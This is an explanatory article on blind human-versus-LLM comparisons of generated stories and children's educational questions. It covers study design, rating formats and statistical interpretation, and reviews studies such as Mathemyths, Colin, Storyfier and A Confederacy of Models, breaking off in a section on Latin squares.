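# Blind human-versus-LLM comparisons of generated stories and open-ended educational questions

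## What a blind comparison of human and AI writing involves

A blind comparison of human and AI writing is an experiment in which people and a language model do the same writing task and readers judge the results without knowing who wrote which. The method comes from research on natural language generation, the field that builds programs to produce text. Most of these experiments use short fiction, and some use teaching materials such as questions about a reading passage. They test whether readers who do not know the author think the model's text is worse than a person's, about as good, or better. The result holds for one model, one set of writers and one set of readers, and it can reverse if any of them changes.

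Paying readers is expensive, so researchers would rather score texts by computer. The usual automatic scores, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that a generated text shares with a human-written reference. This works tolerably for translation, where good answers resemble each other. But a story prompt has an enormous number of good answers, and so does the task of writing an open-ended question, one that invites an extended answer and has no single correct response. Two teachers can write equally good questions about the same page and share hardly a word. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, call overlap scores "mostly uninformative" for this kind of writing. Adding more reference texts may not solve the problem, since van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation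 of automatically generated text*, cite work on machine translation in which extra references barely helped.

*The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) shows that automatic scores can disagree sharply with human judgments. It compared stories by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with stories by several smaller specialised systems. GPT-3 scored below most of the other systems on the overlap scores, but human raters put it well ahead of all of them. BARTScore is a newer metric based on the probability that another language model assigns to a text. Human-written stories scored lowest on it in all three of the paper's datasets, probably because people choose less predictable words.

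### One test, step by step

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether a model could match trained writers at imitating a famous author's style. Their paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, documents its steps unusually well.

A blind comparison begins with the brief, which is the outline, instructions and length limit given to both the human writers and the model. In one study, the brief for each of 50 authors included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style, a detailed summary of the scene and a 450-word limit. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) reprint the brief for the novelist Ottessa Moshfegh, which asks for 250 words about a narrator who replays footage of the September 11 attacks. Researchers have to decide how much the brief should fix in advance. With a tight brief, readers compare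 two treatments of the same scene, so neither side can win just by having the better idea. But inventing the plot is a large part of writing a story, and a tight brief leaves it untested. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) used a looser brief in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, giving their models three sample stories and the words "Once upon a time".

A comparison also needs human writers, whose texts are the baseline against which readers judge the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues hired 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, paid them $75 an excerpt and set no deadline. Using existing stories is cheaper. Clark and colleagues took theirs from a Reddit forum where members answer short prompts, as did Karpinska and colleagues, but a model that beats those hobbyists may still lose to professionals. Chakrabarty and Dhillon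 deliberately excluded the famous author's own passage because judges might have recognised it or found it online.

The researcher then generates the model's text, either by in-context prompting, which gives the model instructions and examples without changing it, or by fine-tuning, which trains it further on chosen texts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon gave three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same brief as the writers. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passage on which the brief was based. It also matters how many drafts the model produces and whether a person picks the best, since picking gives the model the benefit of human taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon generated one excerpt per author from each prompted model. Clark and colleagues discarded and regenerated 11 stories that largely copied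 a sample story.

The human and AI texts need to be similar in length because readers notice a difference at once. It is best to set the length in the brief. Cutting finished texts is riskier, as Xie and colleagues found with their Reddit stories. They trimmed the human stories to ten sentences, so many stopped before any ending, and raters scored them 2.97 out of 5 for interest, against 3.47 for GPT-3's. On a second dataset, where the human stories were complete at five sentences, they scored slightly higher than GPT-3's (3.77 against 3.57), but the difference was not statistically significant. The trimming may therefore explain part of GPT-3's lead on the Reddit stories.

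Source blinding means hiding from raters whether a person or a model wrote a text. Removing the author's name is not enough, because models often add headings, bold type or an opening line that announces the story. Human texts can also have telltale formatting, and Karpinska and colleagues had to repair Reddit stories in which an earlier processing step had split words from punctuation. Cleaning up the formatting does not remove clues in the prose style, and raters who guess the source may let that guess affect their ratings. Researchers also have to decide whether to tell raters that machines wrote some of the texts. Karpinska's team did not tell the English teachers who rated its stories, and the teachers spent time trying to work out what the author of a strange GPT-2 story could have meant. They took 87 seconds per GPT-2 story and 70 per human one.

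The order of texts can affect judgments through fatigue, practice or habit, so Chakrabarty and colleagues randomised both the sequence of pairs and which text appeared on the left. Counterbalancing, a stricter method, uses every possible order equally often, which means 24 orders for four texts. Van der Lee and colleagues think randomising is usually enough.

Researchers disagree about who should rate the texts. Expert judges have training in the craft, such as fiction writing or teaching, while lay readers have none and are often recruited online. Van der Lee and colleagues prefer many lay readers to a few experts, because the experts' opinions may not represent anyone else's. Karpinska and colleagues recommend experts wherever possible, because 42% of the ratings in their online experiments came from workers who typically spent under 40 seconds reading a story and answering four questions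 about it. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed each pair to three MFA-trained judges and about 20 lay readers, and no writer judged their own work.

Readers' judgments depend on the question they are asked. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which excerpt was better written and, separately, which was closer to the original author's style, showing the author's real passage only for the second question. Readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the team excluded those who took less than 30 seconds or had an AI write the justification. The team had publicly registered its hypotheses before the study, which makes it harder for researchers to try several analyses and report only the one that worked.

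### Formats for the judgment

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two texts written to the same brief and picks the better one. This suits the question of whether a model writes better than a person. The rater may have to choose, as in the style study, or may be allowed to call a tie. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), which tested giving a model its instructions bit by bit, reviewers had five options, from "A clearly better" through a tie to "B clearly better". A pairwise result doesn't show how good either text is, since both may be bad.

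A rating scale measures how good each text is. Raters score each text by itself, typically from 1 to 5, though van der Lee and colleagues recommend seven points and several questions per quality. The weakness is that raters differ on what a 3 means. Karpinska and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rate GPT-2 stories and human stories separately. The human stories averaged 3.71 for relevance to the prompt on one day and 3.46 on another, with different workers from the same pool. GPT-2 averaged 3.44, so whether it looked worse than the human writers depended on the day. When workers rated both kinds side by side, the gap was clear, with GPT-2 averaging 2.70 and the human stories 3.49.

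A rubric is a fixed list of criteria on which raters score each text, which helps researchers see why one text is better than another. Yang and Jin (2024), in *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, collect common criteria for stories, including coherence (the sentences and plot connect logically) and a clear, rational ending. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, argue that measures of separate attributes will serve the field better than any single benchmark of narrative quality. Van der Lee and colleagues point to evidence that scores on different criteria correlate more when raters answer all the questions at once than when they see the text again for each question.

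In ranking, the rater puts several texts in order, which makes sense with more than two writers or models. Van der Lee and colleagues report that rankings tend to be more consistent than ratings. But ranking gets laborious as the number of texts grows, because 4 texts make 6 possible pairs and 10 make 45.

### Reading the numbers

Take an invented case. Readers compare 100 independent pairs and choose the model's text in 60. The model's preference share, its percentage of the choices, is 60%. Its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The 95% interval gives the range of true shares that fit the result reasonably well:

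0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.10

If readers prefer the model's text in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 50% to 70%. The bottom of that range is close to an even split, so the result is weak evidence that readers prefer the model at all. If the model won the same share of 400 pairs, the interval would be about 55% to 65%.

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), annotators chose the model's story as the more creative in 12 of 100 pairs. The paper gives an interval of 6.8% to 17.2%, a little narrower than the 6% to 18% from the formula above. Both intervals are far below 50%.

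Many papers report an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. It is the odds of one kind of text being chosen divided by the odds for the other. In the invented case, the model's odds are 1.5 and the human writers' are 40 to 60, or 0.67, so the odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.67, or 2.25. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.87 for the writing quality of fine-tuned GPT-4o among expert judges, which corresponds to a 58% chance that a judge picks the AI excerpt. Misreading 1.87 as plain odds would give 65%.

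Judgments from the same reader are not independent, unlike those in the invented case, because someone who dislikes long sentences will dislike them in pair after pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 10,920 judgments from 544 readers, so they computed their intervals with a method that treats each reader's judgments as a cluster. Majority voting also makes a preference look stronger. For example, if three judges each independently preferred the human text 70% of the time, the majority would prefer it 78% of the time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon decide each pair by majority vote, while the 2025 paper analyses single judgments, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

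Inter-rater agreement is how far raters agree beyond chance. Suppose two raters pick the same text in 70 of 100 pairs, where coin-flipping would produce 50 matches. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters. Weighted kappa, used for graded answers, counts "slightly better" against "clearly better" as a smaller disagreement than A against B. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* uses weighted kappa to compare a language model's ratings with those of people. Over 30 pairs, it was 0.54 on whether the text followed its instructions and 0.08 on creative quality.

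For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with an intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between texts. In another invented example, if the total variance is 4 and differences between texts account for 3, the correlation is 0.75, and the rest of the variance comes from disagreement among raters. Low agreement may mean that the raters were careless, or that they read closely but wanted different things from a story. Their written reasons help researchers tell which.

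### Early results and what has changed

For years, researchers treated human writing as the upper limit for machine writing. Karpinska and colleagues included human stories as a "pseudo upper bound" on the ratings machine-written stories could get. In 2021, a study by Clark and colleagues weakened that assumption. They asked 780 people on Mechanical Turk to say whether short passages came from a person or a machine, a judgment known as a source guess. Participants were right 57.9% of the time for GPT-2, from 2019, but only 49.9% of the time for GPT-3, which is about chance. On stories alone, accuracy fell from 62% to 48%. In 2023, Xie and colleagues found that raters scored GPT-3 stories as high as human ones or higher.

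These results are weaker evidence about quality than they seem. Clark's passages ended just past 100 words, the human stories were unfiltered Reddit posts, and raters cited spelling, grammar and style about twice as often as content when explaining their guesses. By contrast, teachers in Karpinska's study scored the human stories clearly higher than GPT-2's on everything except grammar, even though they rated the two sets a week apart.

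Since then, models have improved greatly, and researchers have raised the human standard by using trained writers and expert judges. More studies now ask which text is better, whereas Clark's team asked people to identify the machine-written one, and their results conflict. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes six earlier comparisons in which average readers preferred AI writing, even to that of famous authors, while literary experts preferred the work of professional writers. Trained annotators also picked the human story in 88 of 100 pairs for *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*. By contrast, *The New York Times* ran a blind quiz for its readers in March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite in an updated version of their paper. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text.

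## Story and question tests inside children's learning systems

Some of the smallest comparisons of human and AI writing come from people building educational software. Before a team uses a language model to make up stories with children or ask them questions about a story, it has to check that the model's text is good enough. The team collects human text written for the same job and asks a few raters to compare the two. The check usually takes up roughly a page of a paper that is mainly about what learners do with the software, and authors tend to leave out details readers need to judge it.

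### The Mathemyths stories

*Mathemyths* (Zhang, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes a voice program of the same name that makes up stories with children aged four to eight and teaches them six early mathematics words (sum, estimate, add, subtract, equal and half). The program runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023). It opens a story with the hero and setting the child has chosen, asks an open-ended question about what should happen next, and continues the plot from the child's answer. Each continuation must use two of the six words and explain them within the story, as when a panda looks for the point half of the way to a treasure 100 steps away.

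To test these continuations, the team collected 16 complete stories, each told in a conversation of six rounds. GPT-4 produced eight through "self-chat", playing both the storyteller and the child. Two graduate students in education produced the other eight by talking to each other, following the same instructions as GPT-4, including the list of mathematical words. The team counted each speaker's contribution to a round as one continuation, which gave 96 continuations from GPT-4 and 96 from the students.

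Three college students working as research assistants judged the results. They had over a year of experience in educational research, and the team had trained them until their ratings agreed well. They saw pairs of texts, one from GPT-4 and one from the graduate students, and made four forced choices.

| What the evaluators had to choose | GPT-4's share | Wins, if there were 96 pairs | 95% interval |
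|---|---|---|---|
| The partner they would rather make up a story with | 53.1% | 51 | 43% to 63% |
| The more creative story, with more twists | 50.0% | 48 | 40% to 60% |
| The story with more mathematical elements | 56.2% | 54 | 46% to 66% |
| The story that children of this age would follow more easily | 46.9% | 45 | 37% to 57% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sets were comparable in quality. The evaluators later explained that GPT-4 had scored slightly lower on readability because it occasionally wrote passages whose language was coherent but whose logic was not.

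The last two columns of the table rest on an assumption, because the team never states how many choices the percentages summarise. The figure of 53.1% fits 51 wins in 96 pairs. It also fits 34 in 64, which is the number of ways to pair eight stories with eight others, and 153 in 288, which is what three evaluators would produce if each judged 96 pairs. Taking 96 as the likeliest, the formula for a preference share gives:

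0.531 ± 1.96 × √(0.531 × 0.469 / 96) ≈ 0.531 ± 0.100

So the evaluators' choices are consistent with a true share anywhere from about 43% to 63%. Even the mathematics result, the widest gap of the four, is consistent with an even split. Treating its 288 choices as independent would narrow the interval to about 50.5% to 62%, which just excludes an even split, but this would overstate the evidence because three people judged each pair.

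A result like this is also weak support for the word "comparable", because a study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. To show that two things are about equal, researchers usually set a margin in advance, for instance that GPT-4 must win at least 40% of the choices, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies above it. On the 96-pair reading, GPT-4 would pass that test for overall preference and fail it for readability. Zhang and colleagues set no margin, which is understandable because they wanted to know whether the model was good enough to use with children, and they went on to study it with 35 of them.

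GPT-4 wrote half of its 96 continuations in the role of the child. Real children sometimes answer in two or three words or say they don't know, and the team wrote separate prompts for those cases. If GPT-4's simulated child gives fuller answers than a four-year-old would, GPT-4 has better material to work with as the storyteller than it will have in use. The comparison may still be fair, because each graduate student also had an adult as a partner, but it doesn't test how well GPT-4 or the students respond to a real child.

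Giving the students and GPT-4 the same instructions is a strength of the comparison, but those instructions may have suited GPT-4 better. The final prompt asks for a 10-word sentence praising the child, two 15-word sentences that each use a mathematical term, and a 20-word explanation. The team spent two months testing its prompts on GPT-4 and revising them when it made mistakes. Nobody did the same for the students, and having to count words and include terms like "subtract" probably kept them from telling the best stories they could.

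Zhang and colleagues do not describe any procedure for hiding the source of a text from the evaluators or for randomising which text came first, though they may have done both. The evaluators were research assistants, who could have known what the project was for, and the preference question asked "Who would you prefer to collaborate with to create a story?" An evaluator who recognised GPT-4 could have taken that as a question about working with a machine.

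Zhang and colleagues also do not report how often the evaluators agreed on these choices. The 50.0% for creativity could mean that all three evaluators saw real differences that cancelled out across pairs, or that they saw none and guessed because the four choices did not include a tie.

### The Mathemyths questions

The test of the program's questions used ratings instead of choices. One of the paper's authors wrote 300 questions. The team used 100 of them to fine-tune GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and took its human baseline from the others. GPT-4 wrote the third set from a prompt containing six example questions by the research team. The same three evaluators scored every question from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Their agreement was high, with intraclass correlations of 0.76 for readability, 0.87 for inspiration (whether the question gets a child thinking and talking), 0.75 for relevance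 to the story and 0.91 for relevance to the mathematical words.

Zhang and colleagues then ran an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the scatter within the groups would explain. A larger value of its F statistic is stronger evidence that at least one group differs from the others. F was 9.4 for readability, 11.4 for inspiration, 17.3 for story relevance and 90.7 for mathematical relevance, all with p below 0.001. In a follow-up test that compared the groups two at a time, the human questions and GPT-4's both scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-3.5's on all four criteria. The human and GPT-4 scores were close to each other.

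These large F values don't show whether GPT-4 matched the human writer, because they come from GPT-3.5's low scores and would be large whether or not the other two groups differed slightly. Zhang and colleagues also leave out the second of the two degrees-of-freedom values normally reported with F. That value depends on the number of ratings, so without it readers can't calculate the smallest difference between human and GPT-4 questions that the test could have detected.

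The human baseline is one author who helped design the study. This person knew what the questions were supposed to do and presumably wrote to the criteria, so in one sense the standard is demanding. But the GPT-3.5 model was trained on the same author's questions, and the author's colleagues wrote GPT-4's examples, so all three sets reflect one small group's idea of a good question. The test shows that GPT-4 could produce more questions of the kind this group wanted, which was what the team needed to know, but not how GPT-4 compares with teachers in general.

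The brief also left a good writer little room to do better. GPT-4 had to write a single question of at most 20 words, in the simple future tense, about what the main character would do or feel next, while nudging the child towards a mathematical word. Both human and GPT-4 questions scored lower on mathematical relevance than on the other criteria, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of advancing the plot and practising a particular word in the same sentence.

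### Why few writers and few stories are a problem

The interval of 43% to 63% treats the 96 pairs as 96 separate pieces of evidence. They came from only eight stories a side, and a dull plot is dull in every round. Suppose the team matched each GPT-4 story with one human story, so that the pairs fall into eight groups of 12. Statisticians correct for grouping by dividing the sample size by 1 + (12 − 1) × ρ, where ρ measures how alike the choices within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than choices from different groups) to 1 (identical). The Mathemyths data do not reveal ρ, but an invented value of 0.2 would give:

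96 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 30

With an effective sample of 30 pairs, the interval for overall preference widens to about 35% to 71%.

That still ignores differences between writers. If half of all education students wrote stories that beat GPT-4's in 65% of pairs, and the other half wrote stories that won only 35%, education students and GPT-4 would be even on average. But a researcher who recruited two students at random would have a one in four chance of getting two strong writers and a one in four chance of getting two weak ones. So half the time the study would show a 65% to 35% lead for one side, and adding raters or more stories by the same two people would not remove it. In Mathemyths the two students made every story together, so the human side of the comparison is a single partnership.

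Psychologists ran into this problem long before language models. Wells and Windschitl (1999) call the remedy stimulus sampling, which means using several instances of the category being studied, and say it is needed whenever those instances may differ from one another. The fullest treatment is by Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. A random factor is anything in a study that stands in for a larger population. Researchers routinely treat participants this way, but the faces or words they show those participants are also a sample, and an analysis that ignores this can produce "significant" effects that vanish with other faces or words. Judd and colleagues had already demonstrated the bias on well-known psychological data in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012).

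One of their examples applies almost directly to writers. A clinical psychologist compares a new therapy for depression with the standard one, and different therapists deliver each. Therapists vary, as patients do, so a conclusion about the therapy has to hold for therapists who weren't in the study. Likewise, a conclusion about writing by people has to hold for writers who weren't in the study. The researchers don't need a sample of models, because they want to know specifically about GPT-4 with a given prompt. They do need a sample of its stories, because the same prompt can produce both good and poor ones.

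Adding raters doesn't make up for having few texts, which surprises many researchers, according to Judd and colleagues. They calculate a study's power, the chance that it will detect a real difference, for a design in which every rater judges every text and each text belongs to one side only. They assume a real difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider medium-sized. On their assumptions, if differences between texts account for 30% of the variation in ratings, a study with eight texts in total can't have power above about 19%, even with unlimited raters. The ceiling works out at about 40% for 16 texts, the number of stories in the Mathemyths test, and 70% for 32. These figures are only a rough guide to the Mathemyths test because its evaluators made choices instead of giving ratings.

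Using more texts helps. Judd and colleagues advise that when one sample is much smaller than the other, adding to the smaller one usually helps more, so a study with 300 raters and 10 stories should add stories. If enough texts exist, it is also better to give each rater different ones than to give everyone the same set, because this greatly increases the number of texts without adding reading time. Mathemyths instead took 12 turns from every story. For the same number of choices, the team could have used one or two turns from each of several dozen stories, though it would have had to find the writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues hired 28 writers for their style study.

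*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new stimuli, and often more of them, because a second group of raters judging the original texts would reproduce any result that depended on quirks of those texts.

A small sample can be enough to detect a large difference. *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) compared stories from a new writing system with stories from an ordinary prompted model, and included no human writers. Three raters judged 30 pairs blind and in random order. A majority preferred the new system's story in 25 pairs, or 83%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%, well above an even split. The new system won 73% of individual judgments, so majority voting raised its share by ten points. The Mathemyths test would probably have detected a difference that large between the graduate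 students and GPT-4, and its results make a very large difference in either direction unlikely for those particular stories.

### Colin, where the human questions lost

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) borrowed much of this design for *Colin*, a storytelling system that also has children draw. Like the earlier system, it uses GPT-4. They evaluated two kinds of text, one extending the plot and the other explaining the story's moral, and two matching kinds of question. Three university students with more than a year of experience in children's education compared pairs, with one item by GPT-4 and one by a person, and chose between them on each criterion.

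GPT-4's text matched the human text on intelligibility and scored higher on logic, attractiveness and overall preference. The human questions scored lower than GPT-4's on relevance to the story. Ye and colleagues think the human writers focused too much on everyday life and general educational goals, and say they often wrote yes/no questions, which leave a child little to say. GPT-4's questions were more closely tied to the plot and invited longer answers.

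GPT-4's questions were rated about as good as human questions in Mathemyths and better than them in Colin, though the same sort of rater judged both. One likely reason is that the human writers differed. An author who knew the questions' purpose wrote the Mathemyths set, while Ye and colleagues describe Colin's writers only as participants. They don't state how many writers there were, what instructions they had, how many pairs the students judged or whether the students knew the source. If GPT-4 was told to avoid yes/no questions and the writers weren't, the test was partly a comparison of their instructions.

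It is fair to mark the human writers down for yes/no questions, since the system exists to get children talking. Marking them down for relevance is less clearly fair. A question that connects the story to a child's own life loses points for leaving the plot, but some teachers would ask it on purpose, and Zhang and colleagues themselves cite research in favour of letting children bring their lived experience into a story. The relevance criterion therefore treated one style of question as worse from the start.

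### Storyfier, with matched pairs

*Storyfier* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the most carefully described story comparison of the three, though its learners are Chinese university students studying English, not children. The system writes short stories around whatever vocabulary a student wants to learn. The team built it by fine-tuning T5, a much smaller and older model than GPT-4, on over 100,000 five-sentence stories by many different paid writers.

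Peng and colleagues picked 20 human-written stories from that collection. They gave the model each story's title and the words in it that appear on China's national college English syllabus, and had it write its own version. Eight PhD students who had published papers in English then rated the 40 stories from 1 to 5, in random order.

| Criterion | Human stories | T5 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.53 | 3.92 |
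| Relevance to the title | 4.58 | 4.33 |
| Interest | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Overall quality | 4.26 | 4.01 |

Of the four gaps, only those in coherence and relevance were statistically significant. Peng and colleagues concluded that the generated stories were adequate for vocabulary learning, a weaker claim than saying they equalled the human ones.

This design avoids some of the problems with Mathemyths. Twenty stories from a large pool of writers are a better sample than eight from one partnership, and matching by title prevents either side from benefiting from easier subjects. Although a story can't be both human-written and machine-written, the same title can be used for both kinds of story, and Judd and colleagues advise crossing factors in this way where possible.

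The matching has a flaw that puts the model at a disadvantage. The human writers wrote freely, and the team extracted the vocabulary from their finished stories, while T5 had to write a story around those words. However, Peng and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 20 stories out of the fine-tuning data, and training on them would have given the model some help.

In Storyfier, the automatic coherence score did not reflect a difference that human readers saw. The score, based on the similarity in meaning between sentences, was 0.42 for the human stories and 0.43 for T5's, but the PhD students saw their largest gap on coherence. Three English teachers who tried the system in later interviews agreed with the students, complaining that the stories lacked linking words such as "nevertheless".

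### One set of questions, three groups of raters

Researchers rarely repeat these small tests, but *ReproHum #0031-01* (Braun, 2025) repeated one that Yao and colleagues published in 2022. Their system, built from small pre-ChatGPT models, generated questions and answers from children's storybooks, and they compared its output with that of an older question generator and with human-written comprehension questions. Five raters, two of them education experts, each scored about nine question-answer pairs for each of 16 passages from four books.

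The human questions averaged 4.95 out of 5 for readability, the new system's 4.71 and the older system's 4.08. Braun gave the same material to five language-technology researchers, who scored them 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14. An earlier rerun by Florescu and colleagues, with undergraduates, had produced scores of 4.71, 4.52 and 4.17. The ranking was the same each time, but the new system's score ranged from 3.85 to 4.71. Braun suggests that raters in 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, may have expected more of machine-written text.

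The reported agreement among raters was harder to reproduce. Yao and colleagues reported a Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted like kappa) between 0.73 and 0.79, but neither rerun could get those values from the original data. Florescu's team calculated 0.43, and Braun's own raters reached 0.41. Yao's significance tests also treated every rating as independent, though two raters scored each question-answer pair and each rater's pairs came from only four books. Both reruns used the original questions, so they show that the ranking holds with different raters but not whether it would hold with different books.

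### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A few newer projects have used human baselines, but the largest of them wasn't blind. For *Multimodal Large Language Models vs. Human Authors* (2025), researchers collected 543 pictures with their Chinese fairy tales from two websites, had five models, including ChatGPT-4.0, write a new tale for each picture, and cut the collection to 50 sets. Fifty students, mostly from education courses, each read one human tale and five generated ones about the same picture and scored them for qualities such as logic and enjoyment. The questionnaire labelled the human tale. Most of the students considered the generated tales very similar to it, but because they saw the label, their answers may have reflected their opinion of AI as much as their opinion of the tales.

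The researchers also chose tales whose human and generated versions resembled each other, and dropped those that were very long, very short or too adult in their language, so that length and vocabulary would not reveal the source or decide the result. This matching was sensible, but it removed the human tales that differed most from a model's. Before the selection, the human tales went well beyond the word lists in Chinese textbooks for the first two grades, while the models could stay within them when prompted. *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (2026) cites the opposite problem in English, a finding that AI stories often use language too complex for young children. A word list at least provides a check on adult raters, who in Mathemyths had to guess what a four-year-old would understand.

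Other recent evaluations have no human text for comparison. In *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (2026), two therapists who work with autistic children rated 21 generated short stories explaining social situations. They found the stories well organised and supportive, but some only partly fitted the goal of the therapy. Without human-written stories to compare, nobody can tell whether therapists writing to the same brief would have missed the goal as often. In *Kahaani* (2024), raters compared children's stories from six models with one another, and in most pairings about 30% of the comparisons were ties. In *SparkTales*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed their assistant for teachers in use with eight teachers and eight pairs of children.

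Pupils' answers can also reveal differences that adult raters miss. In *From Model to Classroom* (2025), generated multiple-choice questions for Portuguese elementary pupils were about as well formed as human-written ones, but the pupils' answers showed that the human-written wrong options were more tempting.

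## Creative-writing judges rating students, professionals and models

Researchers who study creative writing for its own sake have chosen writers and judges more carefully than teams that build story software. In three comparisons from 2023 and 2024, judges with training in writing or literature rated stories without knowing the source. GPT-4 outscored a group of creative-writing students, but models of the same period lost to authors published in *The New Yorker* and to writers from fiction workshops. Those models are now old, so the scores don't describe current ones. The differences between the results are still useful because much of the variation probably comes from who the human writers were and what each side had to write.

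### Giving every rater a story from every source

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, asked for an epic account of a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. They invented a scene unlike anything the models were likely to have seen in training. Twelve models available by April 2023 wrote five stories each: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.2, Bing Chat, Bard, Koala, Vicuna, OpenAssistant, GPT4All-J, StableLM, Dolly 2.0 and Alpaca. Five volunteer creative-writing students wrote one story each from the same prompt, after studying Toole's style and without using a language model.

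The 65 stories were too many for each volunteer rater to read, so the researchers sorted them into five groups of 13, each with one story by every model and one by a student. Two of the ten raters, who were also creative-writing students, read each group. The raters knew that models had written some of the stories but saw only random identifiers. They scored each story out of 10 on ten criteria, for a total out of 100.

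This assignment stops a lenient rater from favouring any source. Suppose one rater adds 10 points to everything. That rater scores exactly one GPT-4 story, one Claude story, one student story and so on, so every source's average over the ten raters rises by one point and the gaps stay the same. If *q* is the quality of a source and *b* is a rater's leniency, then:

average score of a source = *q* + (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*₁₀) / 10 + noise

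The middle term is the same for all 13 sources, so it cancels when researchers subtract one source's average from another's. If they had assigned the stories at random, the lenient rater might have received two student stories and no GPT-4 story, giving the students a two-point advantage. Statisticians call raters and sources "crossed" when every rater judges every source.

Crossing removes only the leniency that a rater applies to all stories alike. It doesn't correct for a rater who dislikes polished prose, or one who doesn't find Reilly funny and so marks down the stories that try hardest to be funny. It also doesn't add stories, and the students' average still came from five texts.

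| Source | Total (of 100) | Originality (of 10) | Epic genre (of 10) | Dark humour (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.2 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| Claude 1.2 | 74.4 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Students | 70.1 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Bing Chat | 69.5 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Eight other models | 32.1 to 60.0 | 1.9 to 5.8 | 3.7 to 5.8 | 1.1 to 3.4 |

GPT-4 led the students by about 10 points. More than half of that lead came from two criteria specific to the prompt, command of the epic genre (3.2 points) and the description of the fight (2.2). The students were slightly ahead on originality and humour. A student who wrote the fight as comedy, as Toole might have done, may have lost marks for not being epic enough.

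GPT-4's lead is also uncertain. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams found no significant difference in total scores between the students and any of the top six models. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval for GPT-4's lead of roughly −3 to 23 points. When the researchers counted each of the ten criterion scores as a separate observation, giving 100 per source instead of 10, the lead became highly significant (p = 0.00031). That test overstates the evidence, because a rater who enjoys a story tends to mark it up on several criteria. In *The Unlikely Duel*, their summary of the work, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2024) warn against reading it as proof of "superhuman storytelling", partly because five students may not represent human writers.

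In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) also had each judge rate every source, but they used professional authors as the human baseline. They chose 12 *New Yorker* stories published between 2020 and 2023, by authors including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a new story from each story's plot, making 48 stories in 12 groups of four.

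Ten experts judged them: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with an MFA. Three randomly chosen experts read each group of four stories, which were shuffled and had the authors' names removed. Judging a group took more than two hours, and each expert was paid $80 for it. Differences in leniency again cancelled out because each expert judged all four stories in a group, and the appeal of the plot cancelled out because those stories had the same plot.

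The rubric had 14 yes-or-no tests, which the team wrote by merging 126 suggestions from eight other writers and teachers about how they judge fiction. The tests cover, for instance, whether the ending feels earned, whether the story avoids clichés and whether it has a meaning beneath the surface. Experts had to justify every answer in writing.

The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. Claude 1.3 passed 30.0%, GPT-4 27.9% and GPT-3.5 8.7%. The gap was widest on subtext, where the professionals passed 88.9% of the time and the best model 11.1%. It was narrowest on pacing, where Claude passed 61.1% of the time and the professionals 94.4%. Experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first in 32 of 36 readings.

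Agreement on single tests was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.41, but the number of tests that different experts passed for the same story correlated at 0.69. So the experts often disagreed about which tests a story failed while agreeing about how many. (The language models that the team tried as judges did not agree with the experts.)

### Latin squares

An expert who reads four stories based on the same plot can compare them directly, but already knows the plot by the second story. This makes it harder to judge whether a story's turns are surprising, which is one of the tests. Shuffling the order spreads this problem evenly across the sources but doesn't remove it.

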